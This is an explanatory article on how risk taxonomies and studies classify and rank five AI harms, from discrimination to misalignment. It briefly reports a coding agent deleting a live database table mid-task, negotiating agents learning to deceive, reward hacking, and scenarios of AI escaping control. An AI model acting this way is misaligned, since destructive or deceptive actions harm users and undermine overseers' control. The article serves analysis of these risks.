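# Familiar and emerging AI harms: how they are told apart and ranked

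## The five harms and the terms used to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, screen job applicants, answer customers and operate other software, and each of these uses can harm people, property, rights or institutions. Researchers often divide the harms into those that people already know and those that they are only beginning to understand. In the executive summary of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud "familiar". They call overreliance, the use or misuse of dangerous capabilities in weapons or cyberattacks, and AI systems pursuing unintended goals "emerging". Their paper presents a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts on the panel rated AI risks of both kinds.

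The weapons and cyberattacks item on that list combines two of the study's categories. One covers people who use AI as a weapon, and the other covers AI capabilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. This comparison leaves out both and covers only the other five harms.

The executive summary gives examples of "familiar" and "emerging" harms but doesn't define either term. As a working definition, a harm is familiar if people knew about that kind of harm before AI and can point to recorded cases. It is emerging if people are still learning its form, causes or scale, whether or not cases exist.

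### What each harm is

Saeri and colleagues took their risk definitions from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue with a taxonomy that sorts risks into named categories by stated rules. Saeri and colleagues report that the taxonomy condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Each of the five harms falls in a different domain. Some of the examples below come from anonymous comments that panellists wrote to explain their ratings, and these are anecdotes and opinions rather than documented cases.

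Discrimination occurs when an AI system treats people or groups unequally, often by race, gender or another sensitive characteristic, and the outcome is unfair. It also includes unfair portrayal of a group. A common example is an applicant who is denied a loan or a job because biased software scored the application. One panellist pointed out that the user of the AI system is the bank, not the loan applicant, who may never learn that a system was involved. Strictly, a system that only works less well for some groups than for others belongs to a related category, which the taxonomy calls unequal performance.

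Loss of privacy happens when an AI system obtains, leaks or correctly infers sensitive information about someone without that person's consent. A model may memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them to a stranger. A system might also infer something nobody disclosed, such as an illness from a person's shopping history. The definition also covers confidential business information. One common cause of these leaks is an employee pasting an internal document into a chatbot run by another company. One panellist recalled Samsung workers accidentally passing chip-design information to OpenAI this way.

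The executive summary uses "fraud" as a short label for a category that also includes scams, blackmail, cheating and targeted manipulation. In all of these, a person uses AI to gain an advantage over somebody else, for example by phoning a victim in a relative's cloned voice and asking for money. The category also covers plagiarised coursework and fake sexual images made to humiliate a classmate, though few people would call either fraud.

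Overreliance is trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability or the situation warrants. One panellist gave the example of lawyers who took briefs citing invented cases to court, and guessed that such a mistake could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. An invented citation on its own would count as false information in the taxonomy, but here the lawyers failed to check it. The definition also includes people who treat a chatbot as if it were a person and come to depend on it emotionally, which could weaken their ties to other people even if every answer they got was accurate.

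Unintended goal pursuit, which many sources call "misalignment", means that an AI system acts towards an outcome that its designers or users did not want. Developers can introduce this fault without noticing. In reward hacking, a system scores highly on the measure used to train it but does not do the job that the measure stood for. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it in new conditions. A panellist described a small example from social media, in which a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code with little supervision) deleted a table from a company's live database. The panellist thought the deletion was a step in the agent's own plan for a larger task that a person had set, and estimated the damage at perhaps thousands of dollars for a small company.

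One expert on the panel did not accept that an AI system can have goals at all, and held that the harm comes from human values imprinted into the model. The panellist who told the database story replied that this reads too much into the word "goal". If a system carries out harmful actions that no human intended, one may as well describe it as pursuing a goal, however the goal arose. This looser usage is more practical for comparing harms because it requires no claim about what a machine wants or feels, and it applies to a deleted table as well as to the far graver scenarios that worry some experts.

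The five harms can overlap. A criminal who uses leaked personal details to impersonate the victim has caused both a loss of privacy and a fraud, and the taxonomy's definition of privacy loss mentions identity theft. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk into the single category that fits it best. This keeps the catalogue orderly, but the size of any one category then depends partly on where the coders put the mixed cases.

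### Harm, risk and expected cost

A harm is damage that has occurred or could occur. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood (how probable it is) and its severity (how bad it would be). The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. According to *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, rules become stricter as the risk of an application rises, so an email spam filter faces minimal rules or none.

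People often use "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. Saeri and colleagues list discrimination among "AI risks", meaning a kind of harm, and one that people already suffer. They also ask experts how severe it could become, which is a question about risk in the narrower sense.

The word "harm" implies a comparison with some alternative, even when the alternative isn't stated. A panellist gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. The number of deaths attributable to the formula depends on whether it is compared with a world in which every patient gets an accurate test, or with the likelier alternative, an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. The same choice of comparison arises for any AI system that replaces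 a flawed human decision.

A useful estimate of likelihood gives the chance that a harm will reach a given size within a given period. Discrimination by AI, for example, is already happening somewhere, so asking only how likely it is would tell us little. The Delphi team therefore asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years from late 2025.

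Severity is the hardest of these terms to define because the five harms do different kinds of damage. The study's scale describes each severity level in ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and privacy. The full list is on the study's web page, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The second level, "minor", covers a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million, a breach of identifiable data about up to 1,000 people, and discrimination that ranges from "clear" to "systemic". Many people would object to ranking systemic discrimination with a $10,000 loss, even if they agreed on all the facts about AI. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across areas. Any single scale for such different harms will contain value judgements like these, which affect every ranking based on it.

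When a harm can be given a monetary value, its likelihood and severity combine into an expected cost. This is the probability of the harm multiplied by its cost or, for harms that recur, the expected number of cases multiplied by the cost of each. In an invented example, a small bank faces two problems. Scammers with cloned voices trick its customers 1,000 times a year, at a cost of $100 each time. A software agent might also wipe the bank's account records, which would cost $10 million, and the bank's engineers estimate a 1 in 100 chance of that in any year.

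- Scams: 1,000 × $100 = $100,000 a year
- Wiped records: 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a year

The bank's frequent minor problem and its rare grave one have the same expected harm. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to devote effort to them in proportion to the expected harm. On that advice alone, the bank should give both problems equal priority.

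The two harms would be equal only on average. Over ten years the scams will cost about $1 million, spread fairly evenly. The chance of ten years without a wipe is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent or so of cases, the bank loses at least $10 million. If it holds $5 million in reserve, it can survive the scams but not a wipe. The average doesn't show this difference, and a bank that wants to stay in business has a reason to give the rarer harm extra weight.

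A second difference favours preventing scams instead. The bank has records of scam complaints from previous years, so it has a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. The figure of 1 in 100, by contrast, is a judgement about something that has never happened at this bank. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost falls to $10,000 a year; if it is 1 in 20, the cost rises to $500,000. Reasonable people could therefore reach estimates that differ fifty-fold. Someone who distrusts such estimates may prefer to spend the money on preventing scams, where the benefit is easier to show.

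Someone can hold either preference and still calculate expected cost correctly, because the calculation doesn't settle how much weight to give ruin or how far to trust an estimate with no past record to support it.

### Where the line falls, and why it might matter

The two labels do not correspond to the bank's two problems, because the definitions do not require familiar harms to be frequent, minor and countable, or emerging harms to be rare, grave and uncertain. Fraud is a familiar harm that can ruin a person, while the panellist guessed that the deleted table in his or her story, an emerging harm, cost a few thousand dollars at most.

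Writers on AI risk also draw the contrast between familiar and emerging harms in different ways. In their abstract, Saeri and colleagues contrast familiar present-day harms with unprecedented and potentially catastrophic ones, which combines how new a harm is, whether it is happening yet and how large it could be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, distinguishes harms by timing. It contrasts real-world harm that general-purpose AI already causes with risks that have not yet materialised. Overreliance would count as an existing harm under this distinction if lawyers have cited invented cases in court filings. The examples given for each group also vary. MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarised the Delphi study for managers in an article that gave discrimination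 and misinformation as the well-known challenges. It omitted privacy and fraud from those examples, and overreliance from the emerging ones.

People who decide where to put money, staff and laws read summaries, even though the short lists of examples in them are not meant to be precise. Some of these readers may take a word like "emerging" to mean that a harm is urgent, and others that it is speculative. This raises three questions: whether the people who classify AI risks separate known harms from anticipated ones, whether any such distinction depends on the age of the harm, the number of recorded cases or how well anyone understands the causes, and whether it changes which harms rank first.

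## How taxonomies sort known and anticipated risks

Few taxonomies of AI risk separate harms that have already happened from harms that people expect. Most sort risks by their causes or by the part of life they affect, so one category can hold both harms that happen daily and harms that have never happened. One exception is a taxonomy by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, which labels each risk either "observed" or "anticipated".

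### Observed and anticipated risks of language models

The DeepMind taxonomy has two versions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks from language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting likely words. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) revises the list and some of the labels.

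Under the 2022 rule, a risk is observed if there is already evidence of it in language models, and anticipated if there isn't but the researchers consider it likely enough to deserve attention. The 2021 version has a standard sentence for each label, describing observed risks as well documented and in need of a mitigation strategy, and anticipated risks as needing further analysis to establish how likely they are and in what circumstances they matter. The researchers expected risks to move from anticipated to observed over time.

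The rule therefore concerns evidence about one technology, regardless of how old a kind of harm is or even whether anyone has suffered it. This leads to some odd results for the five harms.

Discrimination counts as an observed risk. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. The test showed a fault in the model itself, which is enough under the rule, even though nobody was denied a job or a loan because of the test.

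Loss of privacy is labelled both observed and anticipated, depending on how it happens. Leaks of training data are observed. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, repeated phone numbers and email addresses from web pages in its training data, even without malicious prompts. The 2021 version also includes the chatbot Lee Luda, which disclosed people's names, addresses and bank account numbers, and whose maker faced a class-action lawsuit. Inferring private facts that are not in the training data is only anticipated. Researchers had already used tweets to predict people's politics, age and relapses into addiction, but with other kinds of language tools.

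Weidinger and colleagues class fraud as an anticipated risk, although fraud is far older than computers. They even mention a computerised example from 2014, when the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 research papers that software had generated. They treat the case as a warning that people could build similar tools with language models.

Overreliance is also anticipated. Experiments had shown that people believe a chatbot more when it seems human, but most chatbots at the time did not run on language models. The 2021 version gives a reason to expect the problem to grow as models improve. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on the better one and stop checking it.

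Unintended goal pursuit is labelled neither known nor anticipated because it falls outside the scope of both versions of the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. The first version excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and the second refers readers elsewhere for work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Both versions do include a smaller, related problem under the anticipated risk that chatbots will manipulate their users. In one experiment, two AI agents trained to negotiate learned to deceive each other, though nobody had designed them to.

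The researchers applied their rule unevenly. They labelled the reinforcement of stereotypes by chatbots as observed, although much of their evidence came from voice assistants with female personas, which mostly did not use language models either. By the standard they applied to overreliance, they should have labelled that risk as anticipated. They also moved disinformation from anticipated in 2021 to observed in 2022, but cited much the same evidence both times, including a student's fake blog post that reached the top of a popular technology forum. The labels depend on how much evidence the researchers considered enough, and they changed their judgement about that within a year.

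There is now evidence for all three anticipated risks among the five harms, and the most evidence is for fraud. In one count from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of 426 recorded incidents of malicious use involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. TIME used an AI tool to sort incident reports and found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. However, the most common type of system in the MIT tracker makes deepfake videos, so these figures are better evidence of AI fraud in general than of the written scams that Weidinger and colleagues had in mind.

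On overreliance, TIME found a rise in incidents arising from human-computer interaction, including cases of what it calls "ChatGPT psychosis". Lawyers who file briefs with invented cases are a plainer example. On inferring private facts, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Although this was a test rather than an attack, it meets the standard Weidinger and colleagues used for discrimination.

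### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues based their catalogue of AI risks partly on the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. They used it as a first draft, tried to fit risks from other documents into it, and changed the categories wherever the risks did not fit. Many of the risks that did not fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, which the 2022 taxonomy had largely left out. These risks now have their own domain, which includes unintended goal pursuit. The revised taxonomy no longer uses the labels "observed" and "anticipated".

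The repository has two taxonomies instead. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. Its seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The 24 subdomains divide these further. Human-computer interaction, for instance, contains overreliance and the loss of human agency, which occurs when people hand over important decisions to machines. Some subdomain numbers differ between the papers and the website, so it helps to check which document a number comes from. Fraud is 4.3 in the papers but 4.2 on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons.

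The Causal Taxonomy sorts the same risks by three questions about how they arise:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- **Intent:** is the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after the system's deployment, meaning its release for use?

Each question also has an "other" option for risks that are mixed or unclear. A scam with a cloned voice counts as human, intentional and post-deployment. Discrimination can be intentional, as when someone programs a system to be biased, or unintentional, as when a system picks up bias from incomplete training data. Both examples come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents that uses the same taxonomy.

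Intent is harder to apply to unintended goal pursuit. "Unintended" here refers to what the designers and users intend, but coders judge the intent of whichever entity causes the risk. If an AI system deceives its operators to reach a goal, a coder could reasonably mark the risk as intentional, even though no human wanted the deception.

Timing refers to a stage in the life of an AI system, so it does not separate harms that have happened from those that might. A bank that used a biased lending model last year caused a post-deployment harm. A system that might seize control of a power grid in ten years, after its release, is also a post-deployment risk. A system that escapes from a laboratory during testing is a pre-deployment risk, whether the escape happened last month or is only hypothetical.

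The division between pre-deployment and post-deployment risks would be a poor match for the division between known and anticipated ones. Every entry in the AI Incident Tracker is a reported event, yet only 2 per cent of the incidents are pre-deployment. The 2026 edition of the repository also includes risks that have been described but not observed. In it, Slattery and colleagues classed 62 per cent of risks as post-deployment, 13 per cent as pre-deployment and the rest as both or unclear. They add that the two stages are themselves hard to separate, because companies keep retraining and updating models after release.

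The repository can show how often people who write about AI risk mention each harm. In the April 2025 edition, Slattery and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the 65 documents mentioned discrimination and 59 per cent mentioned loss of privacy. Next came AI pursuing its own goals, at 48 per cent, followed by fraud at 40 per cent and overreliance at 32 per cent. The 2026 edition covers 74 documents, and the nine additions can change these shares only to a limited extent. If none of the nine mentioned discrimination, and nothing else changed, its share would fall from 63 to about 55 per cent.

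This order does not follow the division between familiar and emerging harms, since AI pursuing its own goals ranks above fraud. The order also depends on whether one counts documents or individual risks. When Slattery and colleagues counted individual risks, AI pursuing its own goals came first among the five, with 7 per cent of all risks in the database. Discrimination had 6 per cent, privacy and fraud 5 per cent each, and overreliance 4 per cent. The two counts can differ because a document that splits one danger into ten varieties adds ten risks but is still one document.

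Neither count measures how common or serious a harm is, because the repository doesn't record likelihood or severity and gives equal standing to documents with very different kinds of evidence. The nine additions listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) include a taxonomy that Li and colleagues built from 499 reported incidents and one by Chin that traces possible routes to catastrophe, including a sudden loss of control. Risks from both enter the same database, and the repository's two taxonomies don't mark which are records of events and which are projections.

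A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. The percentages are a fair guide to what taxonomies discuss, but a gap of a few percentage points between two harms means little.

### Events, evidence and systemic risks

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates actual harm from possible harm more directly in its AI Harm Framework, which Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase described in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). For each case, an analyst asks who experienced harm and whether an AI system's behaviour led directly to it. The case is a harm event if the harm occurred, and a harm issue if it could occur but hasn't.

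If a company finds during a trial that its hiring software marks down women, and fixes the fault before using the software on real applicants, the case is an issue. If the company had used the software and rejected women because of it, the case would have been an event. The same kind of harm can therefore be classified as either, depending on the facts of the case. Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, such as violations of privacy, which are harder to observe and verify. Saeri and colleagues later adapted the framework for the severity scale in their Delphi study.

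The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a different test for its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a guide for organisations that build or use systems that generate content. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, so it includes older problems such as harmful bias and data privacy. The category "human-AI configuration" covers overreliance, emotional attachment to a system and unjustified distrust of one. Fraud has no category of its own. The profile puts phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, under information security, and convincing fake content under information integrity.

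NIST also limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The profile has no category for unintended goal pursuit. Someone who reads only the list of twelve risks could conclude that NIST judged this risk to be small, but the limit on scope is enough to explain the omission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI. It sorts risks into three groups, which ASIS International describes as risks from misuse, risks from malfunctions and systemic risks. Deepfake fraud falls under misuse, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, falls under malfunctions. Overreliance falls under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy. None of the eight sections on risk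 deals mainly with discrimination or privacy, although the 2025 edition had a section on each.

The experts distinguish known risks from anticipated ones in their descriptions of each risk, rather than through the three groups. They describe the state of the evidence in words and don't use a fixed scale. They consider criminal use of AI-generated content well documented, but say there is still little systematic data on how common or severe it is. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, though those capabilities were improving. These descriptions are more informative than the labels "observed" and "anticipated", since readers learn both that scams happen and that nobody has counted them well. But they make risks harder to compare, because "limited" evidence in one section may not mean the same as "limited" evidence in another.

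The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the word "systemic" in another sense. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help the developers of such models comply with the AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, it singles out four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- loss of control
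- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to highly capable general-purpose models and could spread widely through the products built on them. Its negative effects can be actual or reasonably foreseeable, so a risk does not need a record of past cases. The code lists misalignment as a possible source of loss of control, so unintended goal pursuit is covered. Harmful manipulation is similar to fraud, but it concerns attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so a telephone scam against one pensioner would not qualify.

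The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks, but the drafters removed it before the final version. Developers must still look for systemic risks beyond the four listed and consider fundamental rights when they do. The AI Act also addresses discrimination through its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The code's list therefore shows what Europe expects from the developers of the most capable models, but it covers only some of the AI harms that Europe regulates.

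### The five harms across the schemes

The table shows where each harm falls. It omits the CSET framework because any of the five harms can be either an event or an issue in that framework.

| Harm | Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Slattery and colleagues, domain and share of documents in 2025 | NIST profile, 2024 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
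| Discrimination | Observed | Discrimination and toxicity, 63% | Harmful bias or homogenisation | No section of its own | Not among the four |
| Loss of privacy | Leaks observed, inference anticipated | Privacy and security, 59% | Data privacy | No section of its own | Not among the four |
| Fraud | Anticipated | Malicious actors and misuse, 40% | Spread over several categories | Misuse | Only large-scale or high-stakes manipulation |
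| Overreliance | Anticipated | Human-computer interaction, 32% | Human-AI configuration | Systemic risks | Not among the four |
| Unintended goal pursuit | Outside the scope | AI system safety, failures and limitations, 48% | No category | Malfunctions | Listed as a source of loss of control |

The schemes differ most over unintended goal pursuit. Two of them leave it out, while the EU code includes it in a list of only four risks. Their different scopes could explain this even if everyone agreed on how real the danger is, though some of the people involved may well disagree. DeepMind's researchers wanted to describe the language models of 2021, NIST wanted to cover risks with existing evidence, and the EU's drafters wanted to cover dangers specific to the most capable models.

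Fraud fits the labels worst. Saeri and colleagues call it familiar, while Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind called it anticipated four years earlier, in 2022. Both descriptions were reasonable, because people have always known about fraud, but the DeepMind researchers did not yet have enough evidence of fraud with language models to call it observed. A reader who assumes that "familiar" and "observed" mean the same thing would wrongly conclude that one team had made a mistake.

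Documents can also mislead readers by using the same term for different risks. The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction and overreliance as a systemic risk, while the EU code's list of systemic risks includes loss of control but not overreliance. Slattery and colleagues warn of this problem with "privacy", which may mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. An official who adds up mentions of "privacy risk" or "systemic risk" across documents could be counting several different risks.

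A company that uses a taxonomy as a checklist may miss harms that the taxonomy omits. If it reviews a new coding agent against the NIST list alone, it will look for bias and data leaks, but nothing on the list will prompt it to test whether the agent pursues goals that nobody gave it. If it uses only the four risks in the EU code, it may test for loss of control and overlook employees who accept the agent's work without reading it. The 24 subdomains of the MIT repository are a better starting point because they cover all five harms. The company would still have to judge how likely and how serious each harm is in its own business.

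Governments and research funds that set priorities by how often a risk is mentioned may misjudge its importance. Discrimination appears in about twice as many documents as overreliance, but writers may mention a risk because it is common, because it is grave, or because earlier taxonomies mentioned it. In a separate study of laws and other governance documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found privacy among the most covered topics and suggested that such patterns may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate. If so, a new harm would receive little coverage for some years, however much damage it did.

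Labels such as "observed" also need a date. A fund that relied on the 2022 labels today would still treat AI fraud as an anticipated risk, even though the incident trackers now list hundreds of cases.

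## What makes a harm familiar

Saeri and colleagues divide AI risks in three different ways in the first five pages of their paper. They contrast familiar risks with emerging ones, present-day harms with "unprecedented and potentially catastrophic" ones, and risks that look grave but seem unlikely with risks that are already materialising. Their example of a grave but unlikely risk is human extinction caused by AI, which participants in a forecasting tournament gave a roughly 3 per cent chance of happening this century. Their examples of risks that already hurt people daily are privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud.

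Discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud fall on the same side under all three of these definitions, but overreliance does not. It counts as emerging, yet the lawyers' invented citations suggest that it is already materialising. It also has precedents, since researchers have spent decades studying pilots and other operators who trusted faulty automation. Unintended goal pursuit falls on both sides because it covers both a deleted table and a system that escapes human control.

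The phrase "potentially catastrophic" doesn't distinguish familiar harms from emerging ones either. The panel gave all 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, at least a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. There are reasons to doubt these estimates, but accepting them means accepting that familiar harms are potentially catastrophic too.

### Six tests of familiarity

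People who call a harm familiar could mean at least six things by it:

- precedent: people suffered this kind of harm before AI
- recorded cases: someone has documented cases that involve AI
- understood cause: researchers know roughly how AI brings the harm about
- accepted measure: the people who deal with the harm agree on how to size it
- law or institution: a law, regulator, court or similar body already handles it
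- recognition: the people exposed can usually tell when it happens to them

The table applies each test to each of the five harms.

| Test | Discrimination | Loss of privacy | Fraud | Overreliance | Unintended goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Yes. Employers and lenders discriminated long before they had software. | Yes. People stole files and tapped telephones. | Yes. Impostors and forgers are ancient. | Yes. Operators trusted faulty automation before modern AI. | Partly. Workers game their targets, but older tools did not plan their own steps. |
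| Recorded cases | Yes. Incident databases list over a hundred. | Yes. Chatbots have disclosed names and addresses. | Yes. Incident databases list hundreds. | Yes, but few. Lawyers who file invented citations are the plainest example. | Few. The known cases fall far short of the catastrophe that some experts fear. |
| Understood cause | Mostly. Skewed data explains a lot, but a single decision is hard to trace. | Mostly. Models memorise data, but what they can infer is harder to predict. | Yes. A criminal uses AI to deceive somebody. | Partly. People stop checking a system that is usually right, but emotional dependence is less clear. | Partly. Researchers can explain simple cases better than the behaviour of large models. |
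| Accepted measure | Partly. Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and these can conflict. | Partly. One can count the people exposed, but not what exposure costs each of them. | Yes for money. The humiliation from a fake image has no agreed price. | Partly. Experimenters count how often people accept wrong advice, but daily life has no such count. | No. Test results do not convert into an amount of damage. |
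| Law or institution | Yes. Many countries have equality laws for jobs and credit. | Yes. Many countries have data protection laws and regulators. | Yes. Police, courts and banks all handle it. | Partly. Courts can punish careless lawyers, but few rules deal with dependence on a chatbot. | Partly. The EU code covers it for the most capable models. |
| Recognition | Rarely. A rejected applicant does not see how the system scored the others. | Rarely. People cannot see what a system has inferred about them. | Usually, but late. Victims tend to notice once the money has gone. | Rarely. Someone who doubted the answer would have checked it. | Sometimes. A deleted table is obvious, but a hidden shortcut is not. |

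These entries are judgements, and a lawyer or an engineer could fairly dispute some of them. But many entries would have to change before the five columns fell into two neat groups.

Fraud comes closest to being familiar in every sense, but people who know about the crime can still be fooled by a method they don't recognise. A grandmother may know all about telephone scams and still send money to a caller using an AI imitation of her grandson's voice, because for most of her life a voice was good evidence of who was calling.

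Whether a harm has a precedent also depends on how broadly it is described. The same phone call can be described as deceiving someone for money, which is ancient, or as holding a conversation in a cloned voice, which is recent. Unintended goal pursuit can also be made to look old or new. A system that scores well on a measure without doing the job resembles a call-centre worker who is paid by the call and hangs up on difficult customers, a problem as old as performance targets. But if the harm is described as software that plans its own steps and deletes a database along the way, it is a few years old at most. No level of description is neutral, so a writer can usually choose one that makes a harm look familiar or new.

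Overreliance and loss of privacy have more in common than their labels suggest. Both have precedents and recorded cases, and the people affected often fail to notice. The clearest difference is that many countries have privacy laws, regulators who take complaints, and rules requiring companies to report breaches. Similar institutions deal with discrimination. Having somewhere to report a harm may be part of what makes it seem familiar.

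Both familiar and emerging harms can be hard to measure. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel has figures for financial loss and privacy breaches, but only words for discrimination, from "noticeable bias" up to "systemic oppression at global scale". Overreliance and unintended goal pursuit have no column because they are ways that damage comes about, not types of damage. To rate overreliance, an expert first had to imagine what it might lead to, such as a patient's death or a lost lawsuit, and then rate that. Fraud has no column either, but most fraud causes financial loss, which the scale covers well.

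Of the criteria for calling a harm familiar, recognition matches the usual labels least well. Discrimination and loss of privacy are standard examples of familiar harms, but a person turned down for a flat by a letting agent's software may never suspect discrimination, even though lawyers, journalists and researchers are familiar with this kind of harm.

Experts also differ in which harms they know. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 panellists which risks they had expertise in. More chose each of the two emerging harms, AI systems that pursue their own goals (125) and overreliance (111), than any of the three familiar ones, loss of privacy (106), discrimination (100) and fraud (93). A study that recruits specialists in AI risk will tend to attract people who know the emerging harms, so these figures are weak evidence about experts in general. But they are a reason not to assume that a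 panel of AI experts has the most experience with the harms that everyone else has heard of.

The working definition of a familiar harm depends only on precedent and recorded cases. Overreliance meets it, contrary to the executive summary. Overreliance is also emerging, because people are still learning its causes and scale, especially where users treat a chatbot as a friend. Newer forms of fraud can also meet both definitions. The labels are still usable as long as writers specify in what respect a harm is familiar, and to whom.

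### Dread, novelty and time

Psychologists found that people's sense of how new a risk is differs from their sense of how frightening it is. From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new each was, how well scientists understood it and how many people it could kill at once. Some of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise most of them in two dimensions, which Slovic described in *Perception of Risk* (1987).

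Slovic called one dimension of perceived risk "dread". A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms, and if they feel a gut fear of it. He called the other dimension "unknown". A hazard scores high on this one if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects, and if neither scientists nor the people exposed know much about it. A hazard can score high on one dimension and low on the other. In Slovic's results, people rated microwave ovens as fairly unknown but didn't dread them, while they dreaded nuclear war even though they thought its dangers were well known.

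Dread predicted people's views of a hazard better than familiarity did. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths per year more closely.

Slovic's ratings predate all five AI harms in their present form, so placing these harms on his two dimensions is guesswork. Overreliance seems somewhat like the microwave oven, since its effects are slow and hard to see and few people dread it. Losing a pension to a scammer with a cloned voice could arouse real dread, though people already understand fraud. An AI system that escapes human control would probably score high on both dimensions. Saeri and colleagues write of "unprecedented and potentially catastrophic" harms. "Unprecedented" relates to the unknown and "catastrophic" to dread, and only some emerging harms fit both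 descriptions.

Slovic's "unknown" dimension also combines three qualities that the six tests separate: how new a hazard is, how well scientists understand it, and whether the people exposed know about it. Combining them made sense for the hazards he studied because people's ratings of these qualities were correlated. It works less well for discrimination by software, which has a long history and has been studied extensively but often goes unnoticed by the person who loses a job because of it.

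Researchers in AI ethics have long used another pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", with the same weakness. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this pair merges four separate distinctions:

- capabilities: whether an issue comes from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether its effects on society are immediate or far in the future
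- certainty: how well people understand the issue, or how much they are speculating
- extremity: how large the effects could be

Writers can switch between these distinctions even within one definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who defined near-term issues by timing, as those that society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capabilities, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced. All four distinctions are also matters of degree, so dividing issues sharply into two groups leaves out those in between, such as the effects of AI on a particular industry in five or ten years.

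If "near-term" means current systems with immediate effects and "long-term" means advanced systems with distant effects, neither label covers the lasting effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could make inequality permanent, and whether today's demand for data is changing what people expect of privacy. Saeri and colleagues call these kinds of harm familiar, but their largest effects might still be to come.

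The labels can also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now, and that predicting when superhuman AI would arrive could not settle this.

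Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division comes from a trade-off between how certain an effect is and how extreme it is. Solid evidence has to come from what is already happening, so researchers who want to work on the largest possible effects usually have to accept more speculation. Researchers also choose the same priority for different reasons. One may study today's harms out of a duty to people alive now, and another because advanced AI seems too distant to predict.

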